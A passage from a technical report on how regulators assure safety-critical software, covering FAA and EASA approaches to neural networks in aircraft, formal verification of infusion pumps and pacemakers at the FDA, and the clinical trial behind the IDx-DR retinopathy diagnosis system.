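According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network was a small part of a larger program, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason either. A network that steers an aircraft would presumably likewise have to meet all the level A requirements.

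### The broken link between requirements and weights

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, explains where the usual evidence fails. In conventional software, engineers can explain how each detailed requirement serves a more general one. For the old cruise algorithm, a detailed requirement might be to multiply the fuel flow at each altitude by the time spent there. A reviewer can see why a program that minimises fuel needs that step.

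The equivalent detail in a network is a list of weights, the numbers that training produces. One step might multiply an input by 0.37, and nobody can say which requirement that step serves. In the FAA's words, "those links are broken". Engineers can still check that the software on the aircraft uses the right weights, but they cannot show by reasoning that the weights meet the requirement for good advice.

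The FAA expects its regulations to remain adequate, because they require only that equipment perform its intended function and that the designer reduce the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. But the FAA writes that the existing guidance for showing compliance in software and complex hardware "is not adequate to address learned AI implementations". Engineers may also struggle with failure analysis, in which they list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences, because they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

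The FAA suggests that new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing formal methods and testing tools, and it lists formal and numerical methods as a research topic. It does not commit to requiring proofs. In the meantime, it proposes extensive stress testing of the network and further tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

Records from service play a limited role in this plan. Designers may use them to monitor the network and train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA has no method yet for a system that keeps learning in flight, and treats the question as a lower priority.

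Industry had reached a similar view three years earlier. In April 2021, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, published a statement of concerns known as AIR6988 in the United States and ER-022 in Europe. The committee concluded that the traditional methods were not enough on their own. Besides traceability and explanation, it was concerned about gaps in training data, which can cause unintended behaviour, and about connecting a component whose accuracy is statistical to conventional systems that require dependable output.

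Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, was blunter in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, an October 2025 notice to companies and the armed forces. It says AI differs from ordinary software mainly in its low-level requirements and how to verify them. The authority warns that the resulting risks may be difficult to quantify, and says it cannot yet prescribe a solution that does not rely on the design of the surrounding system. It adds that testing every foreseeable operating condition is infeasible, and that testing "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance".

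### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is useful in conventional software because that software has many branches. Code that handles a failed sensor runs only when a sensor fails, so a coverage report can show that no test has run it. A neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

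The faulty dosing network from the first section shows how little that means:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 6) − ReLU(x − 14) + 50 · ReLU(x − 19.9)

A single test at a reading of 10 runs every operation in the formula and returns a dose of 4, which is correct. That test achieves complete coverage, but the network still gives a dose of 13 at a reading of 20, where the limit is 10.

A stricter measure could require tests in which each ReLU is on, meaning that it passes its input through, and tests in which it is off. It could even require every combination that can occur. This network has four:

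| Reading | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | off | off | off | 0 |
| 10 | on | off | off | 4 |
| 16 | on | on | off | 8 |
| 19.92 | on | on | on | 9 |

All four doses are within the limit, so the network passes again. The fourth test switches on the faulty term but does not make it large enough to push the dose over the limit. A network the size of ACAS Xu's could have far too many combinations for engineers to complete even this inadequate measure.

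Coverage also cannot expose unwanted functions in a network the way it can in ordinary software, because a network has no separate piece of code for each behaviour. Cofer (2023) adds that coverage cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data in a network either. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* reports that Cofer, speaking on a panel, called unintended behaviours the main way AI systems are unsafe and recommended larger sets of validation data. More data would help with the dosing network only if some of the new readings fell in the faulty strip.

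### A draft standard for levels C and D

The committee behind AIR6988 has been writing a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to fill the gap. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other through the tests that check each stage. The draft standard joins two of these Vs to make a W.

The first V covers learning. Engineers set requirements for the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and outputs. They collect data, split it into training, validation and test sets, train the model, and check it against its requirements. The second V covers implementation. Engineers turn the trained model into software or hardware under the existing standards, including DO-178C, and integrate it into the aircraft's systems.

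Engineers can introduce mistakes where the two Vs meet, when they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer. Each piece of converted software may meet its own requirements while the whole behaves differently from the trained model. The draft standard therefore requires engineers to compare the implemented model with the trained one after assembling the pieces.

The first edition stops at level C, the same limit EASA set in its own guidance. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. The edition covers only supervised learning, and the model must stay fixed in service. It excludes human factors and information security.

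The standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027. EASA wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking under the AI Act.

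### Whether to assess the process or the model

The FAA objects instead that the draft puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a model and too little on evaluating the model that ends up on the aircraft. In meetings with industry, it set out six characteristics that it expects companies to turn into requirements and then support with evidence. The examples below, for a cruise-level network, are invented.

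| Characteristic | What the FAA means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | The difference between the network's altitude and the old algorithm's |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The advice for an aircraft heavier than the domain allows |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | The average extra fuel per flight |
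| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | The chance that the advice is within 1,000 feet of the best altitude |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | The shift in altitude when the wind reading changes by one knot |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Whether the data include heavy aircraft in hot air |

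At the August 2025 meeting, the committee defended the standard by arguing that it limits risk in several ways. A company still has to assess the hazards of the whole system and cannot use the standard if the result is above level C. The ban on learning in service removes another source of uncertainty, and the objectives become more demanding as the effect of a failure gets worse. The committee also calls its approach performance-based, because it holds that safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds with an agreed level of error. On this view, the standard does evaluate the product, through the requirements that engineers set for it.

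The FAA has the better argument about what the evidence shows, because Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even a process with a good track record can easily miss the target on its next product. But the FAA's measurements, like EASA's error bounds, depend on good records of the process, since only those records can show whether engineers had already used the test data to choose the model.

The six characteristics could also miss important faults, depending on how the FAA applies them. The dosing network's bad strip lies inside its operational design domain, so it would not count as unintended behaviour under the FAA's definition. The expected error might be tiny because few readings fall in the strip. Measuring sensitivity would expose the fault, as EASA's stability check would, but only if engineers measured the largest change anywhere in the range rather than a typical one. A verifier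 is suited to finding that largest change, so formal methods fit most clearly into the FAA's approach as a way to measure sensitivity.

The British notice supports the committee's position, since the Military Aviation Authority does not accept testing in place of development assurance. If the FAA and EASA also adopt different requirements, companies will have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, fear that the cost would stop some projects. They suggest that the two regulators run joint pilot projects and use their existing mutual recognition agreement.

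### Intent, correctness and innocuity

For software that doesn't suit the existing standards, the FAA and NASA are considering an approach called Overarching Properties. Instead of following a fixed list of objectives, a company argues that its product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
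- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

MCAS, the system on the 737 MAX, had correctness but not intent, because its software did what the requirement specified and the requirement was dangerous. Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that don't.

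Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a hypothetical level A function in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA sponsored the GE study, but the result is not FAA policy. The system keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit with its own neural network. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management computer combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

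The researchers used a network that other engineers had trained on 179,327 flight-simulator images of one runway, all from a camera on the right wing. Those engineers had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to keep the network simple enough to analyse with Marabou. On test images, the network's mean squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

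Since they could not trace requirements to parts of the network, Paul and colleagues worked backwards from the hazards. They asked how the aircraft could lose its steering or steer the wrong way, either of which would be catastrophic, and then what the network could do to cause it. They found, among other causes, that ordinary image noise might mislead the network and that inputs might drift away from the training data, for instance after a change of sensor. To deal with noise, they required the training data to include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output. A separate filter would block images unlike the training data.

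A network can also be wrong about a normal image it has not seen before. Engineers cannot eliminate these errors through training, and the network cannot detect them itself. Paul and colleagues therefore treat any output that could lead to a hazard as a failure, even if such errors are normal for a network, and let other parts of the aircraft handle it. In their example, the flight computer must announce a fault when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

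This last safeguard is weak, which Paul and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling it a simple example. If low sun on a wet runway caused the same error in all three networks, their estimates would agree and the computer would announce nothing. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together in this way, and three networks trained on similar images would probably share even more errors. An announcement is also of little use in the version of the system with no pilot to take over.

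The innocuity argument has a broader limitation, because it requires engineers to deal with every failure in the safety assessment but cannot ensure that they have thought of every failure. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove the list is complete for a real-world system. The study also does not supply the evidence that a real applicant would need. It sets out what engineers have to show but lets them choose the method, which could be a proof, a test campaign or both. The open questions include how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to decide that an image is too unusual for the network, and how to check that a data set is representative. A company would need to answer all of them before the FAA could reasonably approve such a system at level A.

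### Runtime monitors and the FAA's three questions

Engineers can catch errors in flight by comparing three networks, or by using a runtime monitor with a conventional backup, as in EASA's guidance. The FAA calls the second arrangement runtime assurance, and both the monitor and the backup can be developed under DO-178C.

A notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority advises companies to reduce the criticality of AI components through the design of the system, for example with safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques". But EASA's 2024 guidance does not allow a lower assurance level for a network on those grounds.

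The FAA has not decided. Its roadmap lists three questions about such systems, and they are hard to answer for the functions that most need a monitor.

The first question is whether engineers have designed the monitor's model correctly. A monitor for the cruise-level function needs only a table of the aircraft's altitude limits, but one for runway alignment needs the runway's location, which is what engineers wanted the network to find. Satellite navigation might supply that location independently, but the safety case would then depend on its accuracy and availability.

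The FAA also asks why the backup should not be the main system, if it can guarantee safe performance. For some functions, a good reply is that the backup is safe but performs worse in other ways. Staying at the present altitude is a simple and usually safe backup for the cruise-level network, but an aircraft that always did so would burn more fuel. A company could make a similar case for a collision avoidance system whose backup is safe but gives many unnecessary alerts. If no simple method can keep an aircraft on the runway, however, there is no backup, and an aircraft that has just touched down may not have room to take off again.

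The third question is how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee. A proof about the backup alone may show that it is safe from any position within certain limits, but not that the monitor will switch to it before the aircraft leaves those limits. For the switch to happen in time, engineers have to allow for sensor errors and delays when they set the threshold.

AVSI, an aerospace research cooperative, had already asked in an earlier project whether this kind of monitor could work for all machine learning, and research for the FAA has not resolved the doubt. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, assessed runtime assurance among other methods. It still called for new standards and certification processes, and for more research on real-time monitoring.

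### Progress against the roadmap

In 2024, the FAA set dates for some of its plans. By late 2026, it had made more visible progress on individual projects and research than on general policy.

| Planned step | FAA's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue papers for individual projects | Ongoing | Approved for the cruise-level function |
| Draft policy statement asking companies to disclose their use of AI early | End of 2024 | No public draft apparent |
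| Draft policy memo on what to consider when using machine learning | End of 2024 | No public draft apparent |
| Position papers on particular uses, based on several issue papers | Early 2026 | None apparent |
| Research on abnormal behaviour, testing and runtime assurance | End of 2025 | Related reports in June and July 2026, with questions still open |
| Industry standard for learned systems | No date | Still a draft |
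| Advisory circulars, which would set out accepted methods for everyone | No date | None apparent |

The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no documents on 28 September 2026. A draft could have opened and closed for comment before then, or circulated only within the agency. The FAA published a general document on automation, *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), but it was not a step in the roadmap.

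The position papers may be missing because there have been too few cases. The FAA planned to base them on several projects that had enough in common to support a general rule, and a cruise-altitude adviser has little in common with a runway camera. The roadmap estimated that regulators might have agreed methods for highly critical learned systems within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. That estimate now looks optimistic, because the standard for level C is still unpublished and there is no agreement on levels A and B.

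## Infusion pumps: formal methods in medical device software

Medical devices have no counterpart to DO-333, the supplement that lets aircraft makers replace some tests with proof. The FDA came closest in a research project on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs, nutrients and other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. The pumps harmed patients even though they ran conventional software with no neural network.

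The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), a white paper that launched a campaign for safer pumps, counted about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 through 2009. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reported more than 500 deaths among them. Some of these events were due to user mistakes rather than the pump, but manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in those five years. Fourteen of the recalls were in the most serious class, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump, and the FDA concluded that dealing with them case by case had not worked.

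One software fault was "key bounce", in which a nurse presses a key once and the pump registers it twice. In the FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*, a rate of 10 mL per hour becomes 100. Cardinal Health's notice about its Alaris SE pumps, which *Human Error?* reproduces, warned that 4.8 could become 44.8. An investigator could distinguish a bounced key from a typing mistake if the log recorded the exact time of every key signal, but the two would look the same if it recorded only the final rate.

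Other faults appear only after a particular sequence of events. In 2020, Smiths Medical recalled some software versions for its Medfusion syringe pumps, according to an FDA notice quoted by IVTeam. The pumps could deliver too much or too little if something interrupted an extra dose, a user then primed the pump, and the infusion restarted. Testers could easily check each step without trying all three in that order. If a pump allows 20 different actions, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three actions and 3.2 million of five.

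### One verified model for many pumps

FDA researchers proposed a "generic infusion pump", a public reference model of the hazards and safety measures that all such pumps share. The University of Pennsylvania, their partner in the project, lists two models, one for painkiller pumps and one for insulin pumps.

Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2007), in *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model*, describe the painkiller version. This kind of pump supplies a slow background flow, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. The researchers planned to use the model in four steps:

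1. Collect hazards and requirements from experts, and build a model of the pump from them.
2. Prove that the model has the required safety properties, revising it until it does.
3. Generate tests from the model automatically.
4. Run the tests on each manufacturer's pump.

Researchers would do the proof once, and each manufacturer would only have to pass the tests. Arney and colleagues, two of whom worked at the FDA, wanted to make up for a weakness in the agency's reviews. Reviewers relied on documents about how a company had developed its software, and learned little from them about the software's properties.

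The plan had its own weakness, because the proof applies to the model and not to the pump on sale. The tests cover the model's states and transitions, so they could all miss a fault in a feature that a manufacturer adds to the pump but that the model lacks.

The model consists of several state machines, which are lists of modes with rules for moving between them. The pump controller, for example, can be stopped, started, delivering a bolus, changing a setting or sounding an alarm. Some checks need no medical knowledge. They look for situations in which two rules apply at once, in which no rule applies, or in which the machines wait for each other forever. The safety properties, by contrast, come from the list of hazards. If air enters the tubing, the pump must stop before a bubble reaches the patient:

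stopping time < tubing volume ÷ (maximum speed × (1 + speed tolerance))

Suppose the smallest tubing holds 1 mL, and the pump's maximum rate is 200 mL per hour but it may run 10% too fast. The pump then has 1/220 of an hour, or about 16 seconds, to stop.

### Proving that a lockout works

To prevent overdoses, the pump must refuse a bolus until a set time has passed since the last one, however often the patient presses the button. A simplified model with a ten-minute delay needs only two modes:

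- **Ready:** a press delivers a dose, sets a clock to zero and moves the pump to Locked.
- **Locked:** the pump ignores presses. When the clock reaches ten minutes, the pump returns to Ready.

Arney and colleagues explored every state of their model with UPPAAL, a model checker designed for systems with clocks. Time can take infinitely many values, so the checker groups them into ranges. This model has three groups:

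| Mode | Clock |
|---|---|
| Ready | No dose yet |
| Locked | From 0 to 10 minutes |
| Ready | 10 minutes or more |

The pump can start a dose only in the Ready state, when the patient has either had no dose yet or waited at least ten minutes since the last one. It therefore never starts two doses less than ten minutes apart, no matter when the patient presses the button.

Now suppose the designers add an alarm for air in the tubing. The alarm stops the pump in any mode, and clearing it puts the pump in Ready. The checker finds that the pump can now be Ready with the clock at any value, and returns a counterexample in which the patient takes a dose, the alarm sounds, a nurse clears it after two minutes, and the patient immediately takes another dose. Separate tests of the lockout and the alarm would both pass. The designers can fix this by making the pump return to the mode it was in before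 the alarm. The reference model does something similar, with a variable that records whether a bolus was under way.

The proof covers the timing of the doses but not their strength. If the nurse enters the concentration of painkiller in the bag as 1 mg per millilitre when it is actually 5 mg per millilitre, each dose is five times too strong. The pump still waits ten minutes between doses, as the specification requires.

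Arney and colleagues did not report finding faults in commercial pumps, and left comparison with a real pump for later. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (2011) describes how researchers verified the FDA's model in UPPAAL, generated code from it automatically and ran the code on a real pump, where it worked correctly in experiments. They used tests to check that the code matched the model, so the proof did not extend to the running software.

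In 2014, Masci, Zhang and colleagues provided better evidence that formal methods find real faults. They translated the user interface code of an existing medical device into the language of PVS, a theorem prover, and found several design problems that could have led to serious harm.

### What the FDA says about testing

The FDA has long accepted that tests alone are not enough. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) points out that companies cannot try every input, or every path that data can take through a program. Running all of a program's code does not show that the program is correct, and a round of tests that finds no errors "may mean the testing was superficial". The guidance is still current, although the FDA has replaced the section on software for manufacturing and quality systems.

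The FDA's remedy is to combine testing with other checks, such as code inspections, and a controlled development process. The aim is a "level of confidence" that depends on how dangerous a failure would be. The FDA does not recommend any specific technique for reaching it and leaves that choice to the company.

The guidance also reports that the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those 242 recalls, or 79%, the company had introduced the defect when it changed the software after first releasing it. The FDA therefore asks companies to analyse how each change could affect the whole program, and to retest unchanged parts that it might have affected.

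### Basic and Enhanced documentation

Companies applying to sell a device follow the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which sets two levels of documentation, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced applies if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury before any safety measures are considered. Basic applies to most other devices. Infusion pumps generally need Enhanced documentation.

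| Part of the submission | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, architecture, risk file, version history and known defects | Included | Included |
| Detailed software design | Company keeps it on file | Included |
| Plans for maintenance and version control | Summary | Complete plans |
| Tests of the whole system | Full results | Full results |
| Tests of individual units and how they fit together | Summary | Full results |

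Enhanced documentation only shows the reviewer more of the design and the tests. It doesn't call for more rigorous work, as a higher assurance level in aviation would. The FDA's 2023 guidance leaves recommendations about how to develop and verify software to other guidance and industry standards.

The most important of those standards is IEC 62304, which covers medical software from planning to maintenance. It grades the work by the harm the software could cause. HelpMeTest's *FDA Software Validation Testing* summarises the three classes as A, where no injury is possible; B, where an injury would not be serious; and C, where someone could die or suffer serious injury. The FDA accepts a company's declaration that it conforms to the standard in place of its development and maintenance plans.

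Where the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, the FDA suggests assuming that the failure will happen and concentrating on its consequences. This avoids the problem Butler and Finelli described of demonstrating a tiny failure rate through testing. It also means that a company cannot dismiss a lethal software fault merely by calling it unlikely.

### Where a proof fits in an assurance case

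For infusion pumps, the FDA wanted companies to explain how all this evidence fits together. In *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, a guidance from 2014, the FDA recommends an assurance case, a structured argument that the pump is safe for its intended use. It has three kinds of element: claims about the pump, evidence, and arguments that link the two. For the lockout, part of it might look like this:

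- **Claim:** a patient cannot take an overdose by pressing the button too often.
- **Argument:** the pump enforces a delay and a maximum dose, and nurses set both correctly.
- **Evidence:** a proof of the lockout, tests of the pump's clock and flow rate, and trials in which nurses program the pump.

Laying out the argument this way makes gaps easier to see. If the company has the proof but no trials with nurses, half of the argument has no support. The FDA also suggests a separate argument that the company has found all the hazards. FDA reviewers compare the case with reports from pumps already in use, and those reports can undermine an argument that had looked convincing.

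A proof would count as evidence here, but so would test data, analysis or expert opinion. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), a set of slides by an FDA reviewer, collects the guidance's passages on evidence, and none of them singles out mathematical proof. The FDA comes closest to recommending formal methods when it advises companies to use static analysis, which examines code without running it, on all of a pump's software. In 2010 it offered to run the analysis for them. Some static analysis tools, such as Airbus's Astrée, are sound, but others look for suspicious patterns and can miss errors. The guidance doesn't specify a sound tool, so a company could follow it without proving anything about its software.

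In these texts, the FDA accepts formal verification but neither requires nor specifically recommends it. Even the assurance case is only a recommendation, since "should" in FDA guidance means suggested, not required. There is also no equivalent of DO-333 specifying which tests a proof can replace, so a company that produces one has to negotiate that with reviewers or, more safely, run all the usual tests as well. The proof then adds to the cost of approval, whereas at Airbus proof replaced some of the work.

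### Why proof remained rare

In 2007, Arney and colleagues reported that most medical device manufacturers avoided formal methods as too complex and time-consuming. The researchers found that the available tools rarely worked together, and that even a simple device produced a very large number of states to check. They thought companies would adopt formal methods only if doing so made development faster and cheaper. About 15,000 companies made medical devices at the time, and few could have afforded a team of specialists like Airbus's.

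Many of the failures also had little to do with code. The FDA's examples include batteries that overheat, cases that crack and let in water, and a "Start Infusion" key next to the power key. A proof about the software would have helped with only some of the reported problems:

| Problem | What a proof about the software could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm when the tubing is blocked | The alarm sounds whenever the pressure reading is too high | Whether the sensor works and anyone hears the alarm |
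| Key bounce | The software treats signals very close together as one press | How long a worn key can bounce |
| Wrong dose after an unusual sequence | The dose is right after every sequence in the model | Whether the model includes every action |
| Nurse enters pounds instead of kilograms | The software converts units correctly | Whether the nurse notices which unit the screen asks for |
| Battery fails early | The software gives a warning at a set voltage | Whether the battery lasts long enough after the warning |

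Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* for the use of proof in artificial organs, including insulin pumps and the controllers of artificial hearts. They would add formal methods to each stage of IEC 62304. During planning, engineers would write down the properties to prove and the assumptions behind them. They would then prove individual units of code, use a model checker to see how the units interact, and analyse the device together with a model of the patient. At release, the company would list which properties it had proved and which remained unproved. Once the device was in use, monitors would check for violations of the assumptions.

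The list of unproved properties is a particularly good idea. A conventional file lists known defects, but an assessor can't easily tell from it which dangerous behaviours nobody has examined.

Malhotra and colleagues support their case mostly with examples from other industries. In one, engineers built a system that advises whether a helicopter can land safely on a moving ship. They completed about 9,000 proofs on its code and found proof more efficient than testing at catching faults. In another, formal analysis found five timing faults in the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe before launch. Faults of the same kind later interrupted the probe's operations in flight, which suggests that the analysis had not covered all the code.

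These examples show that proof can work on critical software, but the paper does not verify a medical device or compare costs for one. Its corresponding author works for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of analysis. The paper also overstates its case by promising "a device that will never compromise a patient's life". A perfectly verified heart controller can still stop because of a broken wire, and the paper acknowledges such limits of proof elsewhere.

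Two contributors from device makers describe the practical obstacles. The project manager from Fresenius says it is hard to persuade people whose employers judge them on delivery dates rather than defects. The quality specialist from Baxter notes that somebody has to interpret the results and keep the models up to date as the design changes.

Frequent changes can also be a reason to use proof. Engineers can rerun existing proofs after each update, as they do at Dassault, and repair only those that fail. Since four-fifths of the FDA's software recalls came from changes, device makers could benefit at least as much as Dassault. AI models that write proofs should reduce the cost further, so the shortage of specialists is becoming a weaker objection. Proof doesn't solve battery or usability problems, but hardware tests and usability trials address those whether or not the company uses proof.

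### Pacemakers and insulin delivery

A pacemaker or an automatic insulin pump responds to the patient's body, which responds in turn. In 2012, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used UPPAAL to study a pacemaker together with a model of the heart, based on pacemaker specifications released by the manufacturer Boston Scientific. They examined cases in which the pacemaker drives the heart too fast. In one case, an electrical signal from a paced beat travels backwards to the heart's upper chambers. The pacemaker wrongly registers it as a natural beat and paces again, and the cycle repeats. An analysis of the pacemaker alone would not show this loop, because the pacemaker responds correctly to each signal it receives.

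*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) examined bugs in an existing JavaScript algorithm. Despite the bugs, simulated patients did well, and their blood sugar stayed in the target range much of the time. But the paper showed that small errors could build up until the algorithm gave a very different dose. This can happen wherever the algorithm has a sharp threshold. For example, if it stops insulin when it predicts a blood sugar level below 70, an error that changes the prediction from 69.9 to 70.1 would keep the insulin flowing. Average results for simulated patients can easily hide such a fault, as they would hide the narrow faulty strip in the dosing network.

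Simulation is still important in this field. Since 2008, the FDA has accepted a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of some animal trials. *SENTIL* (2026) presents a tool that used this simulator to check an insulin pump against a safety specification. The tool varied seven quantities, including insulin sensitivity, body weight and sensor noise, and checked a 24-hour period in 4.3 minutes. The result is statistical, so it is closer to a large set of tests than to a proof.

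*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) has a more ambitious aim, a provably safe method of controlling an artificial pancreas when the patient's characteristics are uncertain. A doctor could rely on such a proof only if clinical data showed that those characteristics stay within the ranges it assumes during illness or exercise.

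## AI diagnosis of eye disease: clinical testing and documentation at the FDA

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could diagnose patients without a doctor reviewing its answer. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina. Nobody can define this damage in terms of pixel values, just as engineers can't define a runway that way, so the company had no complete specification that it could prove the software met. The FDA relied on a clinical trial and software documentation instead of a formal proof.

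Doctors can often prevent blindness if they find retinopathy early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as they should. IDx-DR brings the test to primary care clinics. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's servers, where software checks that they are clear enough. A set of detectors, most of them neural networks, then looks for signs such as tiny haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single answer. If IDx-DR detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should return later for another test.

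### The trial of 900 patients

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites to measure how often the system's diagnosis was correct. Their median age was 59, and none had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The company froze the software before the trial. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

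Abràmoff founded the company that made IDx-DR, so it matters that outsiders decided which patients had the disease. Professional photographers took a second set of images that showed depth and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first. They also scanned the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the images without seeing IDx-DR's results. Their majority verdict was the reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition.

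Both results were available for 819 patients:

| Experts' verdict | IDx-DR: detected | IDx-DR: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The test detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 patients who did not have it, a specificity of 89.5%. The company had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar so that the trial would include enough people with the disease. After correcting for this, Abràmoff and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

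Both estimates exceeded the thresholds the company had discussed with the FDA in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. But the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true figure could be under the threshold. The FDA might well be stricter now. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA calls conclusions from an estimate without its uncertainty "not generally acceptable in the primary analysis", and in its worked example the lower end of the interval has to reach the goal. The IDx-DR trial also set lower limits in advance, and the results exceeded those.

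The 819 patients exclude 73 others who completed the trial. Forty of these had no expert grading. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The other 33 had photographs that the software rejected, and ten of them had the disease. The label's instructions are to retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, so the quality check works rather like a runtime monitor that passes the case to a person.

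IDx-DR did best on severe disease. It detected 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was at risk, including all 16 with the most advanced form. But 16 is a small sample, and a test that misses 17% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 16.

An imperfect test can still be better than what patients would otherwise get. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The comparison is rough because those studies had different patients. Many patients in primary care, however, were having no eye examination.

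### What an average leaves out

Of the 581 patients IDx-DR reported as not having the disease, 25 had it, or about one in 23. An audit log would contain the same entry, "not detected", for these 25 as for the other 556.

The FDA expected repeat screening to catch many missed patients, because retinopathy usually progresses slowly. If each test were independent, two tests in a row would miss about 1.6% of cases. A smaller study in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, suggests the tests are not independent. Operators photographed each of 24 patients ten times, using two cameras, and IDx-DR gave 23 of them the same answer on every usable set of images. A patient whom IDx-DR misses today would therefore probably get the same answer tomorrow. A later test is useful mainly because the disease may have worsened and become easier to detect.

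Results also depend on where the test takes place. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the trial's stricter reference standard, its use of photographs taken by novices, and its less selective recruitment of patients. A company that submitted only the laboratory result to the FDA would have overstated the system's sensitivity in clinics, however well it documented the test.

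Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, how likely a result is to be correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In the trial, about 24% of patients had the disease and 73% of positive results were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, only about 51% of positive results would be correct.

A proof would have to cover photographs that nobody has taken yet. Four photographs of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the minimum size, contain 12 million colour values. As with runway images, a verifier could realistically check only tiny changes to a photograph already taken. The algorithm that combines the detectors would be easier to verify because it has far fewer inputs. Engineers could try to prove that stronger signs of haemorrhage never turn a referral into an all-clear. The FDA's summary mentions no such proof.

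### The documents and special controls

The FDA classed IDx-DR's software as a "major level of concern" and reviewed ten kinds of document, including a hazard analysis, requirements, design specifications, traceability and a list of unresolved faults. The company also supplied protocols and results for unit, integration and system tests. The FDA concluded that this material gave "sufficient evidence of safe and effective software performance", but still listed clinical testing among the measures against missed disease. Documentation can show that software runs as designed, but measuring how often its diagnoses are right requires comparing them with those of experts.

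No similar device was on the market, so the FDA created a new category and attached special controls, which are conditions that later devices in the category must also meet. eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* lists them. A company needs:

- software documents that fully describe the algorithms, the camera's effect on performance, cybersecurity and the handling of failures;
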